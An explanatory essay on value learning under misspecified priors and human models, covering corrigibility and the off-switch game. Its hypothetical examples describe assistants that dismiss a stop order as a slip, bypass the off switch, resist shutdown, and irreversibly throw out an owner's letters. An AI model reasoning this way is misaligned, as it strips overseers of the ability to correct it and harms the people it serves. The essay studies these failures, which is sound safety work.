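# Value learning with a wrong reward model or prior: why evidence, including a shutdown command, may fail to correct the agent

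## What a value-learning agent consists of

A value-learning agent is an AI agent that does not know what reward it should maximise and infers it from what people do or say. The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. According to the *value learning* page on the forum LessWrong, the idea goes back to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, who suggested giving a machine several possible utility functions (rules that score outcomes), each with a probability, instead of one fixed function.

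The alternative to value learning is to write the goal by hand, which easily goes wrong. Soares argues in *The Value Learning Problem* that a machine acts as its programmers built it to, and that what they formally specified may poorly match what they meant. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, describe a boat-racing program that drove in circles and crashed into obstacles instead of winning, because its reward function was subtly off. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the task to recognising cats. Nobody can write the rule for what a cat looks like, but a program can learn it from examples, and perhaps a program can learn human intentions the same way.

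Suppose a household assistant of this kind is clearing an attic. It has watched its owner throw out old paper for months and is almost certain that she wants the space. Halfway through the job, she tells it to stop. The assistant takes into account that people sometimes say the wrong thing, and it judges that she is more likely to have misspoken than it is to have misread her, so it carries the next box to the skip. The box holds her mother's letters, which the assistant's formula for what she values treats the same as any other paper.

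The assistant reasoned correctly from its assumptions. The question is therefore whether an order to stop can correct an agent that uses mistaken assumptions to interpret the order.

### The five parts

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an example small enough to take apart completely. A person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and can make two items in all. The robot then makes either fifty of each kind or ninety of one kind, without knowing how much she cares for paperclips as against staples. The robot needs five things:

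1. A parameterised reward function, which is a formula for reward with unknown numbers in it. Here the reward for p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q. The unknown number θ, the reward parameter, lies between 0 and 1, and only the person knows it. The reward functions that the formula yields as θ varies make up the robot's hypothesis space.
2. A prior over θ, meaning the robot's probabilities before it has seen any evidence. Here every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
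3. A model of the human, which links θ to behaviour. The robot assumes that she makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one item of each kind if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if it is higher.
4. An updating rule, which turns the prior into a posterior, the probabilities after the evidence.
5. A planner, which picks the action with the highest expected reward under the posterior.

The person's behaviour can change only the probabilities over θ. The other parts stay as the designers wrote them. If she cares whether the staples fit her stapler, no value of θ expresses that, and the robot will not add a term for it however long it watches her. The robot also doesn't check its model of her against her behaviour, because it needs the model to interpret that behaviour. Designers can loosen this a little, for instance by having the robot learn her error rate along with θ. But then they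 have to specify how errors work and a prior over error rates, and the robot takes those as given instead.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives a more general version in which the hypotheses are whole utility functions u. Having seen evidence e, the agent picks the action a that maximises

Σ_w P(w | e, a) · Σ_u u(w) · P(C(u) | w)

where w ranges over possible worlds and C(u) means that u is the correct utility function. Evidence moves the first term, the agent's beliefs about which world it is in. The last term states which utility function counts as correct in each world, and that comes from the programmers. Armstrong is blunt about it: a "moral fact", for such an agent, is just a fact that its programming treats as relevant to its values.

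### One update, with numbers

The usual updating rule is Bayes' rule. If the person takes action a, then

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) · P(θ) / P(a)

Here P(θ) is the prior, P(a | θ) comes from the model of the human, and P(a) is the sum of P(a | θ) · P(θ) over all values of θ. Dividing by P(a) makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose she makes two staples. Under the model, she always does this if θ is below 1/3 and never otherwise, so the posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. The planner needs only the mean because reward is linear in θ. The expected reward is 90 × 5/6 = 75 for ninety staples, 50 for fifty of each kind, and 15 for ninety paperclips, so the robot makes ninety staples.

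That person never errs. A noisily rational human is a modelled person who usually picks the best option but sometimes makes a mistake, and papers model the mistakes differently. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a simple version in which she picks the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the available actions at random, with ε below 0.01. In the office example with ε = 0.009, if θ is in the lowest third, she makes two staples with probability 0.991 + 0.003 = 0.994, where 0.003 is the chance that she picks that action at random. If θ is anywhere else, the probability is 0.003. All three thirds start out equally likely, so after seeing her make two staples once, the robot assigns a probability of 99.4% to the lowest third.

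Suppose she makes two staples again, then two paperclips on the third occasion. The robot's confidence that her preference lies in the lowest third rises to about 99.998% after the second pair of staples and falls to 99.7% after the paperclips, so it concludes that the paperclips were a slip. This is a smaller version of the attic example. The inference is sound if her slips are as rare and as unrelated to one another as the robot assumes, and if a single number between 0 and 1 really does capture her preferences.

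### Three settings for learning from people

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the oldest setting in which researchers study such agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward, whereas IRL infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Classic IRL assumes that the person observed is an expert who is simply doing the task, and doing it optimally. Everitt and colleagues mention a well-known success from 2007, in which a program learned acrobatic helicopter flight from a human pilot and became better at it than he was.

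Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using plain IRL to build helpful machines. The first is that the robot adopts the person's reward function as its own. If she wants coffee in the morning, the robot will want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have some. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes people act like experts quietly doing the task, but people who are teaching explain, repeat themselves and point things out.

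"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models the problem as a game, called an assistance game or CIRL game, between a human and a robot. The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn from the prior. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both observe the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other did. They receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. Because each earns more if the robot finds out what θ is, the robot has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach, without either being programmed or instructed to do so. The paper also proves that the robot can act optimally by remembering only its current beliefs about θ and the current state. This simplifies the math, but it also means that whatever the robot has learned about the human's wishes has to fit into a probability distribution over θ.

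Both players know the prior in this game. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the same assumption in its worked example but notes that this is unlikely to hold in real applications.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) introduced the supervision POMDP, a model in which a human gives a robot orders. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which the agent cannot see part of the situation, here θ. At each step the human recommends an action, and the robot either takes it or does something else. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation and the action, such as a car's speed and distance from the kerb, and θ holds the weights. An order is therefore evidence about the weights, and the robot obeys if the recommended action still looks best after it has taken the order into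 account.

Milli and colleagues define noise differently from Carey. In their model, the probability of an order is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the long-run value of the ordered action under the true θ and β sets how erratic the person is. She becomes perfectly rational as β approaches zero and orders at random as β grows large. Serious mistakes are therefore rarer than minor ones, whereas Carey's person, when she errs, is as likely to recommend a disastrous action as a slightly inferior one. Carey's games otherwise keep this set-up, but allow the robot's reward formula to contain an error.

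### Why designers wanted uncertainty

An agent that treats its reward as certain has a reason to stay switched on, whatever the reward is, even if it has no survival instinct. A robot whose only goal is fetching coffee, for example, gains by disabling its off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes uncertainty about the reward as the remedy. In most planning problems this uncertainty makes no difference, because an agent that cannot learn more about the reward behaves as if it knew the average. An off switch that a person controls changes this. She has reasons for pressing it, so her decision is evidence about what she wants. The paper proves that an agent that treats her decision as evidence never gains by disabling the switch, as long as she is perfectly rational.

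They did not want blind obedience either. A self-driving car carrying an unaccompanied toddler should not give the toddler an off switch. Milli and colleagues describe a similar case in which a child accidentally turns on manual driving mode. The car should refuse, but it should certainly yield to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow. An agent that infers what people want can in principle tell these cases apart.

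Whether an agent built this way is safe depends on what one asks of it. The standard list of demands comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by its operators and has no incentive to prevent or provoke either. For an agent with a shutdown button, the paper sets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
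2. It has no incentive to stop anyone from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get someone else to.
4. It builds other agents, successors included, only so far as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. As long as nobody presses the button, it gets on with its normal goal.

The button represents correction in general, and the paper describes this broader property more loosely. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five conditions. The list has stayed in use longer than the paper's proposals, and Nayebi (2026) still takes it as the definition of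 corrigibility.

The same paper contains an early objection to relying on uncertainty. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans and let it find out what satisfies them. They expect that they can express their dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it resists anyone who tries to switch it off to end the drugging. It was uncertain and learning only about what produces satisfaction, but the programmers' mistake was to make satisfaction the goal. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* makes the general point that an agent that is uncertain about values still has an incentive to resist changes to the framework that governs its uncertainty, even if that framework is flawed.

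Everitt and colleagues note a disagreement over whether an agent's readiness to ignore a shutdown command is a feature, as Milli and colleagues see it, or a bug, as Carey does. The two positions are closer than they sound. Milli and colleagues show that a robot with a correct model does better by sometimes disobeying, but they also warn that a robot's model of human preferences and behaviour will almost certainly be wrong. The toddler's car and the attic assistant discount an order by the same reasoning, but the car's model of its passenger is correct.

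### Three ways to be wrong

Misspecification is an error in the hypothesis space, the prior or the model of human behaviour, all of which the agent takes as given. Carey thinks such errors are quite likely in practice because reasoning over every possible world and set of values is intractable. Designers will therefore have to use approximations, which would need to be free of bugs and misunderstandings.

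The true reward may not be among the functions the agent can represent. The attic assistant's formula has terms for floor space and paper but none for keepsakes, so no values of its unknown numbers can correctly describe what its owner wants.

The prior may give the true reward little or no probability even when the formula can express it. For example, the designers of the office robot might have seen only offices that were short of paperclips, and so spread their prior over values of θ from 0.5 to 1. If they then sell the robot to someone whose θ is 0.1, the prior gives the true value no probability.

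The model of the human may be wrong even if the formula and the prior are fine. For example, a woman teaching a robot to make coffee walks to the far cupboard to show it where the spare beans are. Because the robot assumes that people always take the most efficient route to what they want, it infers that she wanted to visit the cupboard for its own sake.

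## How learning settles on a wrong answer when the right one is missing

An office robot whose prior covers only values of θ from 0.5 to 1 will never learn that its owner's θ is 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by P(a | θ), so a value with a prior of zero also has a posterior of zero, whatever the owner does. That posterior becomes the prior for the next update, so the probability stays at zero however many actions the robot observes. Giving a reward function zero prior probability therefore has the same effect as leaving it out of the hypothesis space.

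The robot can still learn about the values that its prior allows, but only by comparing them with each other. P(a) is the same for every θ, so it cancels in the ratio of two posteriors:

P(θ₁ | a) / P(θ₂ | a) = [P(a | θ₁) / P(a | θ₂)] · [P(θ₁) / P(θ₂)]

Her action multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 triple the odds in favor of the first hypothesis, and so do probabilities of 0.0009 and 0.0003.

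Suppose the robot's model of her includes Carey's random slips, with ε = 0.009 as before. The chance that she makes two staples is then 0.003 for every θ between 0.5 and 1, so the ratio is always 1, and the robot's probabilities don't change even if she makes two staples a hundred times in a row. The mean of θ stays at 0.75, so the robot expects ninety paperclips to be worth 67.5 and keeps making them, although they are worth only 9 to her and ninety staples would be worth 81.

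If the model didn't allow for slips, P(a) would be zero and the robot would have to divide by zero. Theorists usually exclude this case by assuming that every hypothesis gives some probability to everything that can happen. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) write in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* that such an agent "is never surprised". That is true only in a technical sense. The robot's own assumptions gave a hundred pairs of staples in a row a probability of less than one in 10²⁵², which should raise doubts about those assumptions. But that number is P(a), and the update divides it out. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) make the same complaint about robots that misread corrections in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. These robots work out which hypothesis might be correct but never check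 whether any of them is.

### The best-fitting hypothesis

Usually the hypotheses disagree about what the person will do, and the evidence then favours whichever predicts her best. The measure of "best" that matters here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(x) is the true probability of an observation x and q(x) is its probability under a hypothesis, the divergence is

K(p, q) = Σ_x p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

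This is the average, per observation, of the logarithm of the true probability minus the logarithm of the hypothesis's probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only if the hypothesis matches the truth exactly, and infinite if the hypothesis assigns zero probability to something that does happen.

Take a person who chooses between options A and B again and again, and who picks A half the time, each choice being independent of the rest. The agent watching her can represent only two hypotheses, that she picks A 80% of the time or that she picks it 40% of the time, and it starts with equal probabilities for the two. The divergences are

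- for 80%: 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.223 nats per choice
- for 40%: 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.6) ≈ 0.020 nats per choice

The difference, about 0.203, is the average amount by which each choice moves the log-odds towards the 40% hypothesis. After 50 choices the expected log-odds are about 10.1, or roughly 25,000 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis. Multiplying the odds directly gives the same result. Each A halves the odds for 40%, because 0.4/0.8 = 1/2, and each B triples them, because 0.6/0.2 = 3. One A and one B together multiply the odds by 1.5, so 25 such pairs multiply them by 1.5^25, or about 25,000.

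Early on, the 80% hypothesis can come out ahead by luck. After 50 choices, it is ahead if she has picked A at least 31 times, which has a probability of about 6%. After 200 choices, the probability that it is ahead is below 0.1%.

The same argument works for any two hypotheses. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a short derivation. The posterior log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus a sum of terms ln(q₁(x)/q₂(x)), one for each observation. Each term is the same as ln(p(x)/q₂(x)) − ln(p(x)/q₁(x)). Over many observations, the law of large numbers brings the averages of these two parts close to the two divergences, K₂ and K₁. After n observations, therefore,

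log-odds of θ₁ over θ₂ ≈ prior log-odds + n · (K₂ − K₁)

The prior sets the starting log odds between the two hypotheses, and the difference between their divergences from the true distribution sets the average rate at which evidence changes those odds. Truth matters only because a true hypothesis has a divergence of zero, so the evidence cannot favor the other one in the long run.

For the general case, Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a set of hypotheses that depends on the model, the prior and the actual distribution of the data. If the agent has finitely many hypotheses, each of which gives some probability to everything that can happen, this set contains the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the actual distribution.

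With infinitely many hypotheses, more can go wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates near the best-fitting hypothesis on these conditions:

- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The smallest divergence is finite.
- The prior puts enough probability close to the best-fitting hypothesis.
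- The family of hypotheses is not too complex, in the sense that a limited number of suitable sets can cover it.

The last condition is easy to overlook. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the prior puts positive probability on every Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood of the best fit, but the posterior still fails to concentrate there. The first condition is the doubtful one for a value-learning agent, because people form habits, change their minds and react to what the agent does.

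The two hypotheses in the example tie, fitting equally well, if she picks A about 61.3% of the time. At 60%, the midpoint, the agent still settles on 40%, because the divergence is not an ordinary distance. At 61.3% the log-odds wander at random with no trend, so the agent eventually becomes nearly certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, and so on forever. Berk's paper includes an example in which the posterior never converges. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, later gave conditions under which it converges on a single point, again without assuming that the model is true.

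### A small prior and a zero prior

Now suppose the designers add the truth, 50%, as a third hypothesis, but think it so unlikely that they set its prior odds against the 40% hypothesis at one to a million. The truth has a divergence of zero, so it gains an average of 0.0204 nats per choice on the 40% hypothesis. It needs to gain ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats to bring the odds to even, which takes about 680 choices. After another 680, the odds are a million to one in favour of the truth.

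Evidence can therefore overcome even an extremely small prior, and making the prior smaller delays the agent less than one might expect. At one to a billion, the agent needs only about 340 more choices to learn the truth. But if the prior is zero, its log-odds are minus infinity, and no number of choices can raise them.

The two agents are hard to tell apart for a long time, though. After 50 choices, the odds of the truth against the 40% hypothesis have risen from one in a million to less than three in a million. Someone who then inspected the agent that can learn the truth would find it almost as sure of the 40% hypothesis as the one that can't. If it acts on its beliefs in the meantime, a correction that takes several hundred choices may come too late for the person making them.

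Designers could give a little probability to every possibility they can think of. This would have fixed the office robot's problem, because its formula could express θ = 0.1. But the attic assistant's formula has no term for keepsakes, so its designers cannot assign even a small probability to the possibility that keepsakes matter.

### Confidence and truth

Odds of 25,000 to 1 are strong evidence that 40% describes her choices better than 80% does, not that she picks A 40% of the time. If she did pick A 40% of the time, the divergence of the 80% hypothesis would be 0.382 nats, and the agent would reach the same odds after about 27 choices instead of 50. Someone who saw only the two posteriors could not tell which agent was right. A narrow posterior means that the hypotheses still probable after the data are similar to one another, and this happens whether or not the truth was ever among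 the hypotheses considered.

Such an agent treats an order to stop as one more observation. To bring odds of 25,000 to 1 back to even, the order would have to be 25,000 times as probable under the 80% hypothesis as under the 40% one. Even then, it would only have restored the agent's belief in the 80% hypothesis, which is also false.

Sometimes the data cannot distinguish between the hypotheses at all, as when behaviour fits several rewards. In the office example with the original prior, from 0 to 1, suppose that her θ is 0.6. She makes one item of each kind, as she would for any θ between 1/3 and 2/3. The robot's posterior is uniform over that range with a mean of 0.5, so it makes fifty of each, worth 50 to her, when ninety paperclips would have been worth 54. Even if she makes one of each every day for ten years, the robot's mean estimate of θ will stay at 0.5, because her behaviour is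 equally likely under every value in that range. If the robot's designers had happened to put most of the prior near 0.6, it would have made the paperclips from the first day. The robot's choice therefore depends permanently on the prior, even though the prior gives the true θ reasonable weight and the human model is correct.

A false hypothesis isn't always harmful. Kleijn and van der Vaart point out that a statistician who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the right regression curve. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, a worker decides how hard to work under a progressive tax, where each extra pound of income is taxed at a higher rate than the last, but she doesn't realise that the rate depends on her income. If she thinks that tax is a fixed share of income, she learns the average rate, assumes it applies to her next pound and works too hard. If she thinks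 that tax is a straight line that need not start at zero, she learns the slope of the real schedule around her own income and works exactly the right amount. Her model is false in both cases and she never finds out, but in the second case her errors don't affect her decision.

That is the best a designer can hope for from a misspecified value-learning agent, but nobody can arrange it without knowing which errors matter. The attic assistant's model may predict well which newspapers its owner throws out but fail on the box of letters.

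### Lock-in through the agent's own actions

So far the agent has only watched. An agent that acts also influences what it sees next, so it may stop producing the data that would prove it wrong.

Suppose an assistant cooks dinner for someone every evening and scores 1 whenever she enjoys it. It knows that she enjoys stew half the time, but it has never cooked curry. It gives 99% probability to the hypothesis that she would enjoy curry on 20% of evenings and 1% to the hypothesis that she would enjoy it on 80%. The second hypothesis is true. The expected score for curry is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.206, which is less than the 0.5 for stew, so it cooks stew. Her reaction to stew gives it no evidence about curry, so it repeats the same calculation the next evening and cooks stew again.

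The hypothesis space includes the truth here, and about half a dozen curries would make the odds even, on average. But the assistant has to cook them first, and each curry lowers its expected score by 0.5 − 0.206 = 0.294. Even if a single curry settled the question, there is only a 1% probability that it would lead to a gain of 0.3 per evening, so the expected benefit is 0.003 per evening. The assistant would need 98 later evenings to break even. If it plans less far ahead, it never cooks curry, which is the right choice given its beliefs.

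Replacing the 1% prior with one that covers more hypotheses would not guarantee that the agent does better. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some prior probability to every environment a computer program could generate, so no such environment is missing from its hypothesis space. Yet for any policy π that a program could follow, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow π as long as doing so yields more than a tiny amount of reward.

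The construction starts with any mixture of environments, ξ, that covers all the computable ones. It adds a new environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows the policy π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from π. The new environment has a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture has a weight of ε/2. With ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the weights are 0.5 and 0.005, or 100 to 1. Both predict the same observations for an agent that follows π, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 however long it does so. A departure from π is worth at most 0.005/0.505 ≈ 0.0099, because it earns nothing in the new environment and at most 1 in the original mixture. AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

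The policy can be very bad. If the task is to predict bits and π gets every third bit right, AIXI scores 1/3, which is worse than guessing. AIXI can also get stuck forever on a slot machine that pays almost nothing, with a better one beside it. Its forecasts of the reward from its own policy still converge to the truth, and it is wrong only about what would happen if it did something else.

A designer probably wouldn't choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter call it unnatural, and they offer their result partly as a guide for the search for a natural one, which they say had not succeeded. The result also has exceptions. In the prediction task, an agent that cares only about the next reward is too short-sighted for the threat to work. And in a class of environments where no mistake is permanent, a Bayesian agent that looks ever further ahead eventually acts optimally. But an agent can get stuck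 without a universal prior or an adversary, as the dinner example showed. This happens if its prior makes a departure from routine seem probably bad and it cannot find out without departing, and most priors that a cautious designer would write are a little like that.

Later work has extended the result without changing the diagnosis. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the same problem and suggests reducing it with more exploration, for example by Thompson sampling. An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. The assistant would cook curry on about one evening in a hundred at first, and more often after a few successes.

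Exploration can be harmful. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an exploring agent whose performance, on average over time, approaches the best possible whatever the prior. To achieve this, it has to take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Some exploratory mistakes, such as a bad curry, matter little, but others can't be undone. If an attic assistant throws out a box to learn whether its owner minds, she loses the letters inside.

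### Acting on a false model

If the truth is missing from the hypothesis space, exploration isn't enough to find it. Thompson sampling draws only from the posterior, so it never draws a hypothesis that has probability zero. Gathering more data of a different kind may make a different false hypothesis fit best.

For people in this position, the economists Esponda and Pouzo define a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which someone acts optimally given her beliefs, and her beliefs include only the hypotheses that best fit the data her actions produce. They prove that if the behaviour of such learners settles down, it settles on one of these equilibria. Fit is weighted by how often she takes each action, so an action she never takes provides no check on her beliefs about it, as in the example of the stew and the curry. But in their framework, her beliefs can stay wrong even if she keeps experimenting.

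Their example is a monopolist who can charge a price of 2 or 10. At 2 she sells 34 units on average and earns 68. At 10 she sells 2 units and earns 20. She believes that sales equal a − b × price plus some noise. Setting a = 42 and b = 4 would match both averages, but she considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and of b from 3 to 3.5. As long as she charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3. These values predict sales of 10 units and revenue of 100 at the higher price, so she raises the price. At 10 she sells only 2 units, and the values that fit this predict revenue of more than 50 at the lower price, so she lowers it again.

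Neither price is stable. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 in 35 cases out of 36 and 10 in the remaining one. The best fit is then a = 40 and b = 10/3, which implies that the two prices bring in the same amount. She keeps trying both prices and seeing the results, but she never discovers that one brings in less than a third as much as the other. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, note that actions sometimes don't converge and study the harder question of what happens then.

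A false assumption can also make learning harmful. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies people who are overconfident about themselves and uncertain about some outside condition that affects what they should do. In a broad class of situations, learning systematically leads them away from the correct belief and towards worse performance.

In a simplified example, a farmer is certain that her skill adds 8 to the value of each harvest, when it really adds 5. Each unit of fertiliser adds f, and the true f is 4. Buying e units costs e²/2, so she does best to buy as many units as she thinks f is. She starts with the correct belief about f, buys 4 units and expects a harvest worth 8 + 16 = 24, but it is worth 21. Because she cannot doubt her skill, she blames the fertiliser and concludes that f = (21 − 8)/4 = 3.25. Next year she buys 3.25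 units and the harvest is worth 18, so she lowers her estimate of f to about 3.08 and cuts back again. Eventually she buys 3 units and believes that f is 3. The harvest is then worth 5 + 12 = 17, which matches the 8 + 9 = 17 she expects, so she has no reason to correct her belief.

If she had instead underrated her skill, putting it at 2, she would have first concluded that f was 4.75. She would then have bought more fertiliser, revised f down to 4.63 and stayed near 4.65. Her error would have shrunk a little after the first year, whereas the overconfident farmer's error grows. This fits the finding in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* that underconfident people's mistakes are self-limiting and do little damage.

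*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports an experiment in which overconfident participants formed increasingly mistaken beliefs, as Heidhues and colleagues predicted. Letting them experiment and gather new information did not help, and in some cases made matters worse. A machine need not share their overconfidence, but the farmer's error depends only on her being certain of one false number while she learns another, and every value-learning agent takes some numbers as given.

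### Updating more slowly

Bervoets and colleagues, in a version of their paper from October 2025, offer a partial answer that gives up Bayes' rule. Their agent moves only part of the way from its old belief to the Bayesian posterior:

new belief = (1 − γ) · old belief + γ · Bayesian posterior

The weight γ shrinks as observations accumulate, for example as 1/n. The slow agent's predictions provably converge to those of the best-fitting *mixture* of its hypotheses, whereas a Bayesian's converge to those of the best single hypothesis. In the earlier example, the slow agent ends up assigning probability 1/4 to the 80% hypothesis and 3/4 to the 40% hypothesis, which average to the correct prediction of 50%. The Bayesian ends up certain of the 40% hypothesis.

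How the agent slows its learning matters. Another common proposal is to raise each likelihood to a power below one, so that every observation counts for less. Bervoets and colleagues show that this leads to the same false certainty as Bayes' rule. With a power of one half, the agent needs 100 choices instead of 50 to reach odds of 25,000 to 1.

If she picked A 90% of the time, no mixture of the 80% and 40% predictions could match that rate. Even an agent that predicts her choices perfectly may not know what she wants, because it has only divided its belief between two false accounts of her. Bervoets and colleagues state that their agent also cannot identify the truth if its model excludes it.

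Slow updating also has a drawback when the model is good enough. In one example, an agent must infer which of two states it is in from a signal that is right two times out of three. If it believes the signal is wrong nine times out of ten, a Bayesian agent becomes certain of the wrong state, while a slow-updating agent ends with a probability of 7/24, or about 29%, on the right one. If it instead overrates the signal, believing it is right nine times out of ten, a Bayesian agent becomes certain of the right state, but a slow-updating agent never gets past 17/24, or about 71%.

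## When a shutdown command counts as evidence

An agent that treats an order to stop as one more observation has two decisions to make. It has to decide whether the order should change its plans, and before that, whether to leave people able to give the order at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the problem to a game with at most two moves, the off-switch game. A robot has an action in mind, and it can do one of three things:

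- act at once, bypassing the off switch
- switch itself off
- tell the human what it intends to do and wait, so that she can let it go ahead or switch it off

The action is worth U to the human, where a negative U means harm, and a shutdown is worth 0. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Both receive the same payoff. Bypassing the switch stands for anything that keeps her from interfering, including acting before she can react.

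Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the action proceed when it is worth U. If the robot waits, it expects E[π(U)U], because the action pays U if she allows it and nothing if she doesn't. Without her, the robot would act if E[U] is positive and switch itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The incentive to wait is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot waits if Δ is positive and decides for itself if Δ is negative.

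A positive Δ requires that her choice depends on U. Suppose the robot believes she is equally likely to press the off switch whether the action is good or bad. Then π is a fixed number p, and waiting is worth p · E[U]. This is never more than max(E[U], 0), so the robot never gains by waiting.

### A human who never errs

A perfectly rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. To find Δ in this case, multiply each positive value of U by its probability and add up the results to get G, the expected gain. Do the same for the negative values and drop the minus sign to get L, the expected loss. Then E[U] = G − L. If the robot waits, she blocks the bad outcomes and allows the good ones, so waiting is worth G. Therefore

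Δ = G − max(G − L, 0) = min(L, G)

If G is larger than L, the robot would otherwise act, and waiting saves it L. If G is smaller, the robot would otherwise switch itself off, and waiting gains it G. Neither G nor L can be negative, so Δ can't be either.

But Δ is positive only if G and L are both positive, so the robot must give some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. If it rules out harm, L and Δ are both 0, and it expects waiting and bypassing the human to be equally good. It then has no reason to leave the switch alone, and even a slight drawback to waiting will make it bypass the human.

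This condition depends on the robot's beliefs about U, not on U's true value. Δ can be exactly zero for a disastrous action if the prior assigns the disaster zero probability.

### Two assistants and an owner who errs

Suppose an assistant is about to clear an attic, and its owner makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, regardless of the stakes. A cautious assistant thinks the boxes probably hold junk, which would make clearing them worth +10, but sees a 10% chance that they hold keepsakes, which would make it worth −20. A confident assistant has a reward formula with no term for keepsakes. It is unsure only how badly the owner needs the space, so it sees a 90% chance that clearing the boxes is worth +10 and a 10% chance that it is worth +2.

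| | Cautious assistant | Confident assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at once | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 |
| Waiting | 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 20 = 8.45 | 0.95 × 9.2 = 8.74 |
| Δ | 1.45 | −0.46 |

The cautious assistant waits for her decision, but the confident one clears the attic without asking because it believes she could change the outcome only by mistakenly stopping something good.

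Suppose the boxes do hold keepsakes, so the true value is −20, and she manages to press the switch anyway. The confident assistant expects a press 5% of the time whether the value is +10 or +2, so the press doesn't change its probabilities. It still expects 9.2 from clearing the attic and concludes that she pressed by mistake. For the cautious assistant, a press is 19 times as likely if there are keepsakes. The probability of keepsakes rises from 10% to about 68%, the expected value of clearing the attic falls to about −10.4, and the assistant stops.

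There is a general connection between obeying a press and allowing one. Whenever E[U] is positive, the definition of Δ rearranges to

Δ = −Pr(press) · E[U | press]

where E[U | press] is the value the robot would expect from the action after seeing her press the switch. For the cautious assistant, this is 0.14 × 10.36 = 1.45. The robot gains by leaving the switch alone only if a press would convince it that the action is harmful. If it would dismiss the press as an error, it also has a reason to prevent it. Carey's criticism of this approach starts here, since a mistake in the agent's model can leave a shutdown instruction with no information to convey.

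If the owner can err, the prior must give harm a high enough probability, not just one above zero. If the cautious assistant gave keepsakes a probability of 1% instead of 10%, acting would be worth 9.7 and waiting about 9.4, so it would bypass her. It would wait only if the probability were above about 2.6%. Starting from 1%, one press of the switch would raise the probability of keepsakes to only 16%, and the assistant would carry on. A second press would raise it to 78% and make the assistant stop, if her errors are independent. But she can press twice only if the assistant has left her a working switch.

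Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error. The choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the human's chance of judging correctly in each of those cases. According to their result, a robot that would otherwise act should wait if the harm the human can be expected to prevent is greater than the benefit she can be expected to block by mistake.

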